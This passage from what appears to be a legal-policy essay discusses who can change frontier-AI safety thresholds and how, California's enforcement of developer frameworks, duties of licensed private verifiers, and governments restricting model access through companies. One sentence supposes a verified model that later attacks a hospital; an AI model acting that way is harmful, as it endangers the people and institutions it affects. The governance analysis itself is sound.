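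The delay is useful when an agency wants to relax a safeguard and harmful when it needs to tighten one. American law partly deals with this by letting agencies skip advance comment when they have good cause, such as an emergency. The European Commission can already amend the AI Act's compute threshold, but the European Parliament and the member states' governments have at least three months to object.

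Under the June order, the NSA's director could raise the American threshold after consulting a few other officials. He would not have to publish a proposal or give reasons, and outsiders might never learn that the level had changed. A developer that raised its own threshold would have to disclose more, because SB 53 would require it to publish the new level within a month.

### Where the distinction fails

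A developer's framework is a private document, but California enforces it. Kingsbury and colleagues observe that national law usually treats private bodies as clubs, free to run their own affairs unless the state has explicitly delegated public power to them. A framework resembles a club's rules, except that it binds only the company that wrote it. But because the attorney general can fine a company for breaking its framework, a company that loosens its framework changes its own legal duties. People can therefore fairly ask it for some of what they would ask of a regulator, such as its reasons before the change takes effect.

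The distinction also fails for a private verifier that acts for the state, such as an IVO licensed under the FRONTIER Act. By Kingsbury and colleagues' reasoning, that delegated power should carry public duties. A developer that gets a harsher verdict than a rival should be able to ask why, and a hospital should be able to find out why the verifier accepted a model that later attacked it. Freedom-of-information law might cover the reports the verifier sends to the government, but not its working papers.

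Governments can also act through companies. The Commerce Department sent a letter barring foreigners from Fable 5, and Anthropic then cut off its American customers as well. An American who lost access could complain to Anthropic, which would blame the letter, or to Commerce, which could answer that it had restricted only foreigners. An organisation that asks for early access to a new model could face the same problem, because the company proposes partners and the government clears them, so either could say that the other had refused.

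American courts have some experience with this problem. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association proceed with its claim that a former head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop the group because of its political views. The Court held that officials can't use threats against private companies to suppress speech they dislike. The ruling concerned free speech, so it would help a customer that lost access to a model because of the customer's own opinions. A customer refused for no stated reason would have a much harder time, since it would first have to find out who made the decision.
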